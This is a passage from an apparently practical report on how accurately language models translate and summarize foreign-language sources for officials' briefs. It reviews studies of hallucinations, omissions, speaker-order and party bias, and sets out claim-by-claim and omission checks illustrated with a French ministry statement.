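Results from the 24-language benchmark suggest that a one-step model summarizes and translates at the same time, so there is probably no hidden source-language draft for a tool to inspect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For three of the models, in 12 languages with non-Latin scripts, the researchers checked which words the model was closest to producing at each layer. Signs of translation and summarization appeared together, late in the stack. In Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, both rose sharply at layer 29. Almost no sign of a summary in English, the source language, appeared at any layer.

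Hallucinated items, such as numbers and dates found in neither the article nor the reference summary, became likely in the same late layers. The Qwen models produced them with high confidence, so a tool that flags only uncertain words would probably miss them. Omitted items had a probability near zero at every layer, so a checker has to go back to the source to find them.

The researchers also tried to correct errors at that point by nudging Qwen3.5-2B's internal state toward the one it has when it summarizes in English. This raised consistency in Korean from 3.05 to 3.25 but lowered it in Georgian from 1.34 to 1.19. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have.

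### Distortion from repeated generation

Every staged route feeds the output of one step into the next. In an extreme test of this, *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure what share of the statements in each version were supported by the original. One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the load had become a single slab, the write-off had become damage, and the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, the fine was in dollars and a bus was paying it instead of the driver.

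Getting from source text to brief takes two or three steps, so the version after two rounds is more relevant than the one after a hundred. The changes after two rounds are also more dangerous, because a reader would notice nothing odd about them.

On news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Adding languages increased the distortion. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with two models taking turns at random, only about 6% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing the text in English, without translation, also distorted it.

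A strict instruction not to add, omit or change anything slowed the damage. A low temperature also slowed it, although it did not help in Belem and colleagues' test of certainty.

These were models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but larger ones also accumulate errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models a chain of editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. Documents handled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94 to 97 out of 100 for agreement with the original after one edit and its reversal, and 72 to 81 after ten such pairs. The errors were few but severe. These figures don't predict how a translation chain would do, because editing a ledger isn't translating. But requests like "make it shorter" and "now adapt it for the minister" put a brief through the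 same kind of chain, so it is safer to write each new version from the source than from the previous draft.

### Passing the original text along

Mazumder and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce the information lost between steps in a translation chain. Their standard chain translates a question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back, and the last step receives only the English answer. In the modified chain, the last step also receives the original question, its English translation and the model's reasoning. They ran both chains with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on ten sets of questions covering 285 languages.

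The modified chain did significantly better in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, and significantly worse in two. It helped most consistently with open-ended questions, whose answers are closer to a brief than multiple-choice or arithmetic answers. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, gained least and lost 3.7 points on one multiple-choice set. Most of the benefit came from passing on the original question. Passing on the English reasoning without it helped little and sometimes made the answers worse.

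A chain needs this kind of help because the first translation step can change the meaning of the source. An LLM judge rated only 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations into English as faithful. Many of the faults were in formatting, but in 7.5% of translations the model changed something like an action, a condition, a negation or a quantity. The mine-clearance clause in the Tarsel statement is a condition that could be changed in this way.

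The equivalent for a brief is to give the summarizer both the French text and its English translation. If the translation has "will reopen", the summarizer can still find *pourrait* ("could") in the original. It is uncertain how much this helps, because Mazumder and colleagues tested question answering, not summarization. *Beyond English* (2025) gives some further support for mixing languages. Across a range of tasks, translating selected parts of a prompt into English worked better than translating all or none of it.

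### Which route to use

The studies differ on the best route. One step did best with two of the four models in the 24-language benchmark, while Han and colleagues found two stages better, especially in low-resource languages. The difference is partly due to the models used, since gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-2B also did better with two stages in low-resource languages. With a capable model and a widely used language, the differences are small enough that the choice should depend on the need for checking.

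The case for translating the whole document, keeping the translation, and giving the summarizer both versions is stronger when the decision is important. Machine translation into English is often good enough for this. For *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, speakers of eight languages rated 78 translations by GPT-5-nano, a small model. They found some loss of nuance but no translation that materially distorted the meaning. This was only a spot check, with one rating per text.

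Another option is to write the brief in one step and make a full translation separately, only for the reviewer. Errors in the translation then can't get into the brief, and if the two texts conflict, the reviewer knows that one of them is wrong. Writing briefs in one step with no translation is suitable for sorting a large pile of documents, provided that someone translates the important ones before anyone acts on them.

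A full translation is a less reliable record when the document is long. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kocmi and colleagues that even strong commercial models leave out significant content when they translate very long documents. A reviewer who treats such a translation as complete won't notice the gap. Translating in sections, such as the individual speeches in a debate, and numbering the paragraphs makes missing passages easier to spot. Shorter sections may also improve quality. In *DocHPLT* (2025), two small models translated better after training on ten-sentence chunks than after training on whole documents.

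Input limits can also keep the later parts of a long document out of the summary. Wang and colleagues gave their models only about the first 3,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of each document. Text in some languages reaches the limit much sooner than in others. Han and colleagues found that Lao text takes nearly seven times as many tokens as English in GPT-5's system, but 2.3 times as many in Gemini 3 Pro's.

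For lower-resource languages, the choice depends on who is available to check. If a colleague speaks the language but has little time, summarizing before translating gives that person a paragraph to compare with the source instead of a long translation. But the summarizer must be able to handle the language, and it can mix up related languages. Han and colleagues found models treating the Ilocano word *lawas*, "week", as if it had its Cebuano meaning, "body".

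Translating through a pivot language makes sense only when no good direct route exists. The pivot text should be kept on file, and the last step should take both the pivot text and the original as input.

For some languages, no automatic route is safe yet. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken mainly around Lake Chad. For medical conversations, the models often invented the entire output, sometimes on the right topic. A brief based on sources in these languages has to start with a human translator.

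## Checking for invented and altered statements

Whichever route a brief has taken, someone who reads the source language can check it by hand in three steps:

1. Split the brief into single claims, each with only one thing in it that could be wrong. "At most 40 trucks a day" makes two claims, because the number could be right and the limit wrong. Who said something and what they said are also separate claims.
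2. Find the passage behind each claim in the original text and copy it next to the claim. A translation isn't enough, because the brief may repeat a mistake in it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. "Supported" means that the passage says the same thing, perhaps in other words. "Contradicted" means that the source deals with the point but says something different, and "absent" that no passage deals with it.

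"Absent" is the slowest label to assign, because the checker has to read the whole source before concluding that nothing in it supports the claim. The label applies even if the checker knows the claim is true. Programs can also attempt this kind of check. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect different kinds of hallucination in several languages in *Halluverse-M^3*. Because the check starts from the brief, it can't find anything the brief left out.

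### The check applied to a faulty brief

This new brief of the Tarsel statement contains several errors:

> The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing will reopen to aid convoys on 14 March if army engineers finish clearing mines from the access road. The crossing would admit at least 40 trucks a day. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, opposes the date, but the ministry considers her objection premature.

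| Claim in the brief | Passage in the French | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The news comes from the Interior Ministry | *Le ministère de l'Intérieur indique* | Supported |
| The reopening is for aid convoys | *rouvrir aux convois humanitaires* | Supported |
| The crossing is certain to reopen if the condition is met | *pourrait rouvrir* ("could reopen") | Contradicted |
| The date is 14 March | *le 14 mars* | Supported |
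| Reopening depends on clearing mines from the access road | *à condition que le déminage de la route d'accès soit achevé* | Supported |
| Army engineers are clearing the mines | None | Absent |
| The figure is 40 trucks a day | *40 camions par jour* | Supported |
| That figure is a minimum | *au plus* ("at most") | Contradicted |
| Anna Velk is the regional prefect | *La préfète de la région, Anna Velk* | Supported |
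| She opposes the date | *s'est opposée à cette date* | Supported |
| The ministry considers her objection premature | *qu'elle juge prématurée* ("which she considers premature") | Contradicted |

Each of the three sentences contains supported claims and at least one error, so a checker who marked whole sentences would have to reject the entire brief without knowing which claims to fix.

The error in the last claim is the hardest to spot, because the French does contain an objection and the word "premature". But *elle* ("she") has to be the prefect, since *ministère* is masculine, and she considers the date premature. A strict checker might mark this claim absent instead, as the source doesn't report the ministry's opinion of her objection. The claim has to be removed under either label.

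The marks don't show how much each error matters, so the checker still has to grade them on the severity scale.

This 48-word brief contains 11 claims. At that rate, a full page would contain around a hundred, so a checker with little time should start with the claims the decision depends on.

### Details that are easy to get wrong

Six kinds of detail are worth checking again even when a claim seems to match its passage. Most of the real cases here come from a 2025 test in which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check AI assistants' answers to news questions. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and its companion, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), describe these cases.

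- Negation. French sometimes uses *ne* with no negative meaning, so *à moins que le déminage ne soit retardé* means "unless mine clearance is delayed". Silence can also turn into a "no". Perplexity reported that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor permits it.
- Numbers. The figure may be right but apply to something else. ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, but that was the figure for the UK alone.
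- Dates, including the order of events. ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared the man convicted of the crime. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way.
- Names. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, although its source named the right speaker.
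- Who did what to whom. Gemini reported that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes. The law banned selling and supplying them.
- Certainty. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a politician, so this was one person's opinion.

Several of these errors change only a word or two. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", because the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The difference could matter to voters, who might forgive one more easily than the other.

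### Hallucination rates on difficult texts

Wang and colleagues had people count errors in cross-lingual summaries, but the models they tested are now old. More recent counts come from related tasks, such as translation alone, and depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose.

The clearest example is a benchmark from Alibaba and Tianjin University, described in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It began with about 4 million English texts, each assigned to one of 11 target languages, including Arabic, Russian and Japanese. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max) translated every text, producing about 16 million translations. Three other models voted on which translations contained hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the candidates. This left 5,435 confirmed cases, or about one for every 3,000 translations.

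The researchers then had 17 models translate the source texts of those 5,435 cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance.

Every text in the set had already caused at least one model to hallucinate, so these rates are higher than in everyday use. Across the full collection, the rate was highest for texts of under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. At that rate, an office that had 1,000 ordinary short texts translated could expect two or three hallucinations, not 330. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

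The selection also makes the ranking of models hard to interpret. Four of the 17 models had produced the original errors, so only those four were tested on texts they had already failed on.

Wu and colleagues counted only four kinds of failure in the 0.24% rate: text left in English, output in the wrong language, endless repetition and added information. Most readers would notice the first three, but additions are harder to see. In one case, the English said that someone had got a TV box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that they had bought it on Tmall, a shopping site. Additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, whereas about the same share of GPT-4o-mini's were in the wrong language. The count left out omissions and ordinary mistranslations, such as a wrong date or a lost "not", and covered only translation out of English.

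Very low rates need the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues found that leading models had a hallucination rate of 0% on older benchmarks, which had become too easy for them. A buyer who hears either figure from a vendor should ask how the test texts were chosen.

Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, had professional translators mark the hallucinated words in a much larger collection of 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs, to help developers build detection programs.

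### Major errors in translations from Pali

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) is more relevant to English readers. It audited English translations from Pali, the ancient language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, and counted altered meanings as well as invented ones. It also used much newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each translated 1,700 passages in May 2026.

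The 6,800 translations were too many to read closely, so a program first picked out suspicious ones. It measured how far each translation was in meaning from the average of three published human translations, and flagged those more than one and a half times as far from it as the human translations were on average. Three judge models then compared the 1,203 flagged translations with the Pali and the human versions. They considered most of them (865) defensible, but found minor errors in 169 and major errors, which would materially mislead a reader, in another 169.

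Omission was the most common major error, but nearly all the omissions came from one model:

| Kind of major error | All four models | Grok 4.3 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted or cut-off text | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong religious term | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong person or role | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Added or invented text | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong negation or reversed meaning | 18 | 13 | 5 |
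| Abbreviated passage not filled in | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 169 | 116 | 53 |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini usually produced complete text, and their typical major error was a wrong term or confusion about who did what. A check for missing text would therefore have caught many of Grok's errors but few of theirs.

One machine translation from Pali contains such a confusion. In the original, the daughters of Māra, a tempter figure, try to console him after he has failed to sway the Buddha. They promise to catch the Buddha like a wild elephant, tie him up and bring him under Māra's power. In the translation, they promise to bind Māra and put him under their own control. A quick check could miss the error because the English reads well and keeps the snare, the elephant and the promise.

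Major errors found in the flagged translations affected 0.5% of GPT-5.5's passages, 1.1% of Gemini's, 1.5% of Claude's and 6.8% of Grok's. The true rates are probably higher. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations that the program had not flagged and found major errors in three. At that rate, around 80 of all the unflagged translations would contain major errors, although a sample of 200 is too small for a precise estimate. The judge models also missed a third of the major errors in a test set that the same researcher had labeled, and a third of the errors they called major were not major.

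The rates for Buddhist scripture may not carry over to the documents officials usually need summarized, such as a ministry's press release. The models had less training text in Pali than in French or Chinese, and Metzger and colleagues made the task harder by turning off step-by-step reasoning where possible and providing no surrounding context. But specialized terms whose exact meaning matters are just as common in law and military affairs, and a checker should look them up instead of trusting a translation that sounds right.

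### Distortions in summaries of Urdu newspapers

Khanum and Bashir (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, come closer to the making of a foreign-language brief, because they look at summaries. Their paper for the world congress of library associations concerns researchers who use AI to get through large archives of Pakistani newspapers. They selected 120 Urdu articles published since 1947 on religion, regional politics and relations between civilians and the military, and used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3. They describe four types of distortion:

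- omission of politically or religiously relevant information
- loss of cultural meaning that the Urdu wording carries
- factual distortion
- reversal of the source's judgement, so that the translated version negates the position the article took

Reversal is potentially the most damaging error for a decision maker. An embassy may want to know how the local press received a new security law. If the summary presents a critical editorial as supportive, the ambassador will get the answer backwards, even if the summary describes the law correctly.

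A claim-by-claim check can catch a summary that reverses an article's position, but only if the checker treats that position as a separate claim, such as "the newspaper opposes the law". Support for such a claim may be harder to find than support for a date. An editorial can make its position clear through irony or a religious allusion without saying "we oppose", so the checker may need to copy out several sentences and explain how together they show the position.

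The distortions were much more frequent in newspapers from before 1990. Khanum and Bashir blame errors made by the software that turns scanned pages into text, and a lack of early Urdu journalism in the models' training data. When a brief is based on scans, the checker should compare it with the image of the page, because the extracted text may already contain the error.

The study is better evidence that these distortions occur than of how common they are. Khanum and Bashir chose the articles deliberately rather than at random, and the articles cover sensitive topics where wording matters a great deal. All three models are old. The abstract lists the distortions but also says the articles "will be analyzed", so the findings may be preliminary.

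### The broadcasters' test of AI assistants

The EBU and BBC's test covered the most languages, but it measured more than summarization. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

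Problems with sources were the most common. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant issues.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 18–22 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 18–22 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18–22 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 18–22 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 20 |

The assistants were about equally accurate but differed in how well they showed where their claims came from. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the fires in Los Angeles, for example, Gemini repeatedly credited its statements to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

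All the assistants sometimes cited real pages that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it. Some links led to pages that had never existed. When a brief draws on several documents, a checker can therefore use a footnote only as a starting point and still has to find the passage.

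Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant issues with those quotes. In one, Perplexity quoted a statement that Türkiye had not met the criteria for joining the EU, but the European Parliament had actually said that the criteria were not open to negotiation. Quotes are harder to check in an English brief on foreign-language sources, because each one is a translation and can't match the source word for word. Printing the original words beside the English would let someone who reads the language check the quote quickly.

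These percentages include errors in finding and choosing articles as well as in reporting what they said, so none of them is an error rate for summarization. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford because it had found an article from 2006. That was an error in choosing a source, which a summarizer working from a document supplied by the user wouldn't have to do. In the case of the Ukrainian minister's remark, the assistant had the right article but misreported it, which is the kind of error that matters for a brief. The EBU and BBC did not count the two kinds separately.

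The instructions may also have caused some of the sourcing problems. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. The test also provides limited evidence about translation, since an assistant that answered a German question from German articles did not have to translate anything.

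The assistants were already improving at the time. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The versions tested in 2025 are now out of date. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so the test had probably not been repeated in full by then.

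## Checking for omitted content and unheard speakers

The Tarsel brief that omitted the mine-clearance condition would pass a claim-by-claim check, with every claim marked "supported", because nothing in the brief shows that the condition is missing. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the source and check whether the brief includes each important point.

LLM judges have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made faulty copies of notes from English medical consultations, removing one fact from some and adding or altering something in others. Eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model then scored the correct and faulty notes against the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always scoring the faulty note lower, the judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50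 to 0.63 for omissions.

Telling the judge to look for missing information as well mostly made it flag more notes in general. With that instruction, judges that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did worse when a text had fewer omissions, and better when placeholders marked the gaps. A brief that leaves out one condition without marking the gap is therefore a hard case.

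People may not share this difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, but caught only a quarter to a third of either kind.

### Listing what must survive

The remedy is to turn "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions about specific points:

1. Before opening the brief, read the source with the note about the decision at hand, and list the points that must survive. Hedges, conditions, limits and speakers each get their own line.
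2. Copy the original words next to each point and grade how serious its loss would be.
3. Read the brief and mark each point as present, partial or absent.

A checker who reads the brief first is likely to list whatever the brief mentions. Here is another brief of the Tarsel statement:

> The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing could reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, once the access road is ready. It could then take 40 trucks a day. One official has raised concerns about the date.

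| Must survive | French | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry is the source | *Le ministère de l'Intérieur indique* | Present |
| Reopening is possible, not certain | *pourrait rouvrir* | Present |
| The date is 14 March | *le 14 mars* | Present |
| It depends on clearing mines from the access road | *à condition que le déminage de la route d'accès soit achevé* | Partial: no mines |
| 40 trucks a day is the maximum | *au plus 40 camions par jour* | Partial: no limit |
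| The regional prefect opposes the date | *La préfète de la région […] s'est opposée à cette date* | Partial: no name or office, and opposition has become "concerns" |

The French source supports each statement in this brief at least loosely, so a claim-by-claim check might pass it. But the list shows that the logistics chief would learn nothing about the mines from the brief.

Partial marks need the most care, since part of a fact can make the whole fact seem present. Fox and colleagues had the most trouble with facts that the original note stated twice. When they deleted one statement and left the other, none of their usable methods detected the deletion.

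A list also helps models avoid false alarms. In one of Fox and colleagues' methods, a model extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step looks for each fact in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt for both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Flags are worth following up, but even the single prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that a brief is complete.

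The grades also need written criteria. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, they agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although a different pair of models did the grading. An existing human summary can't replace the list. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written for medical datasets and found that every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered.

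When the sources are in several languages, there may be nobody who can read them all and write the list. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to divide the work. Thirteen teams entered systems in the evaluation, most of them writing English reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. For each language, assessors who could read it picked out the useful facts and put them into English, so that one person could decide what a report had to contain.

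The best systems covered only about 23% of the required points. The shortfall can reflect search and citation failures as well as omissions, because the systems first had to find the articles among four million, and a point counted only if the cited articles fully supported the sentence.

### Reconstructing each speaker from the summary

For a debate, a hearing or a negotiation, the list needs a line for every speaker. Cunningham and colleagues automated that kind of check for European Parliament debates. They sampled 50 debates, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They chose debates from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts after that parliamentary term.

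Five models wrote English summaries of each debate: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, and the small open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model applied four methods to both the multilingual transcript and the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

To score a summary, another model, Qwen3, reads it without seeing the debate and writes down everything it attributes to one speaker: the issue, position, arguments and proposals. A program compares this reconstruction with the original speech and repeats the process for every speech. If the summary ignored someone, the reconstruction is empty and scores zero. The score for the whole summary is the average over the *n* speeches:

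fidelity = (1/n) × Σ similarity(speech, reconstruction)

The similarity measure is BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest to it in meaning in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy debate about office spending to show why this indirect approach is necessary. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table compares the researchers' speaker-by-speaker score with two ordinary scores for the whole text, including ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words.

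| Summary | BERTScore, whole text | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Both ordinary scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below the reversed summary, which says John opposes doughnuts. The reversed summary uses almost the same words as the faithful summary but attributes them to the wrong people. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the two faulty summaries lowest.

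But the paraphrase scores only 0.06 higher than the reversed summary and 0.21 lower than the faithful one, so rewording still lowers the score a lot. The method is better suited to comparing groups of speakers over many debates than to passing or failing one summary. The reconstruction step seems sound. Three experts checked what Qwen3 had extracted for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate and complete.

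### Speaking order and summarizing in stages

The strongest influence on how well a summary represented a speaker was when that person spoke. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it with a regression in which *x* runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end:

logit(fidelity) = a + bx + cx²

The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), keeps the predicted score *p* between 0 and 1, and the squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4, *a* is −0.174, *b* is −4.410 and *c* is 3.311. Halfway through a debate, the formula gives −1.55, or a predicted fidelity of 0.17.

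The table gives predictions calculated this way from the published coefficients. "Direct" means the model summarized the whole debate at once, and "staged" means it used the more elaborate of two methods that divide up the work.

| Model | Direct: start | Direct: middle | Direct: end | Staged: start | Staged: middle | Staged: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
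| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In direct summaries, the Claude models favored people who spoke early, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 showed only a mild decline. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which models answering questions from many documents made the best use of information at the beginning or end of their input.

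Telling models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on any model's order bias. It also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, lowering the predicted score from 0.50 to 0.32 at the start of a debate and from 0.42 to 0.28 in the middle.

Summarizing in stages worked better. The model first summarizes each speech on its own, so no speech is in the middle of a long input at this stage. Each summary follows a fixed template with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotes. The model then writes four summaries across all the speakers, one each for issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and combines them into the final text.

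This made the treatment of speakers more even in all five models, but the table shows that with the Claude models and GPT-5, that was partly because the first speakers' scores fell. The change could make summaries less useful to an embassy that mainly wants to know what the minister who opened the debate said.

Sorting the material by theme also seems essential. When Phi-4 skipped this step and wrote the final text directly from the speech summaries, its predicted score for the last speaker jumped to 0.55, while the score for speakers in the middle stayed at 0.08. Gemma 3's summaries also favored speakers near the end. The choice of model matters more than whether the summary is written in stages, since GPT-5's direct summaries represented speakers in the middle better than any other model's staged summaries.

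Summarizing in stages also helps a checker, who can compare each speech summary with its speech and trace a missing speaker to the step that omitted them. But it adds more rewrites, each of which can distort something.

### Speakers of lower-resource languages

Cunningham and colleagues sorted the Parliament's languages into four groups by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text the models had learned from in each language. In all five models, speakers of lower-resource languages scored worse. Language had a smaller effect than speaking order, and summarizing in stages mostly didn't help.

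Surprisingly, the penalty remained when the models summarized the official human translations into English. This suggests that difficulty reading the lower-resource languages was not the models' only problem.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations may have lost information. The Parliament's translators sometimes work through a pivot language, and the score would reveal any loss because it always compares the reconstruction with the original speech. But English is a common pivot, so many of the translations into English probably needed no intermediate step. This explanation also can't account for the penalty in summaries of the multilingual transcript, which didn't use the official translations.

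A weakness in the similarity score could explain both results. BERTScore compares an English reconstruction with a speech in another language by using a small multilingual model that represents meanings as numbers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such models are less reliable for lower-resource languages. A perfect English reconstruction of a speech in one of those languages might therefore score lower than an equally good reconstruction of a French speech. The sample also contained few speeches in the smallest languages.

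Measurement error is the simpler explanation, but the study can't rule out real neglect. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models that answered questions from documents in several languages cited English documents more accurately than those in other languages. The gap was larger for lower-resource languages, and widest when the document to cite was in the middle of the input. This could disadvantage people who speak languages other than English in a multilingual transcript, but not speakers in a transcript entirely in English.

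Scoring English summaries of a sample of speeches written by professional translators would help settle the matter. If those summaries showed the same penalty, the measure would be at fault. Until then, the result is a good reason to check by hand how summaries cover these speakers, but it is weak evidence of how badly models represent them.

### Party differences

Summaries by the Claude models represented left-of-center parties more fully than other parties. Phi-4 did the same when it summarized in stages. Its direct summaries omitted so many speakers that no difference between parties was detectable.

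BERTScore recall measures how much of the speech reached the summary, and precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech. The favored parties did better mainly on recall, so the models seem to have left out more of what the other parties said, rather than inventing positions for them.

A quick first test for this bias is to count the speakers from each party in the debate and in the brief. The counts may differ for a good reason, such as a decision that depends on only two of the parties, but whoever wrote the brief should be able to explain the difference.

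### Summaries that hide disagreement

A brief can draw on every source and still hide their disagreements. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied this with English film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics held opposite views on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting.

The researchers compared two ways of summarizing reviews. In the first, a model reconciled the reviews as it wrote. In the second, a model recorded each critic's verdict on seven aspects, a program calculated the set of verdicts with the smallest total difference from all the critics' verdicts, and a language model then wrote the summary.

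When Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, worked out the verdicts before summarizing, GPT-4.1 scored its summaries 6.4 out of 10 for showing disagreement, up from 1.2. Their whole-text BERTScore rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, so a buyer who saw only that score would not have noticed the improvement. Larger models such as GPT-5 could produce reasonable summaries without this step.

Recording the positions before writing is the part of the method that is useful for a brief. Calculating a compromise is less suitable, because a decision maker usually needs to know who disagrees with whom. "Officials have mixed views on the date" fairly averages the ministry's and the prefect's positions, but the diplomat couldn't tell from it whom to lobby.

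Summaries of large collections, such as responses to a public consultation, may also omit unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions written in English by people in the United States. For two of the questions, 1,000 people gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from that of most Americans.

Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as large as 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. When a program identified unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size was not the cause.

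These gaps are small, and the scores came from a model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The two definitions of a minority also covered almost entirely different people. Many who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, and people with rare arguments often didn't know their arguments were rare. A checker who wants to protect minority views therefore has to choose which kind matters for the decision.

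Unlike the parliamentary study, this one found that the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. The tasks may explain the difference. Among 300 short, anonymous answers, a point made in the middle has probably also been made near the beginning or end, but a parliamentary speaker's position is lost if the summary skips their one speech.

### A statistical guarantee of coverage

None of these checks gives a figure for how often a summary will keep important content. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, provide such a figure for summaries made of sentences copied from the source. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate.

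The user makes two choices: β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the share of documents for which it may fail to do so. The method then works as follows:

1. People who know what the reader needs mark the important sentences in about 100 sample documents.
2. A language model gives every sentence a score for importance.
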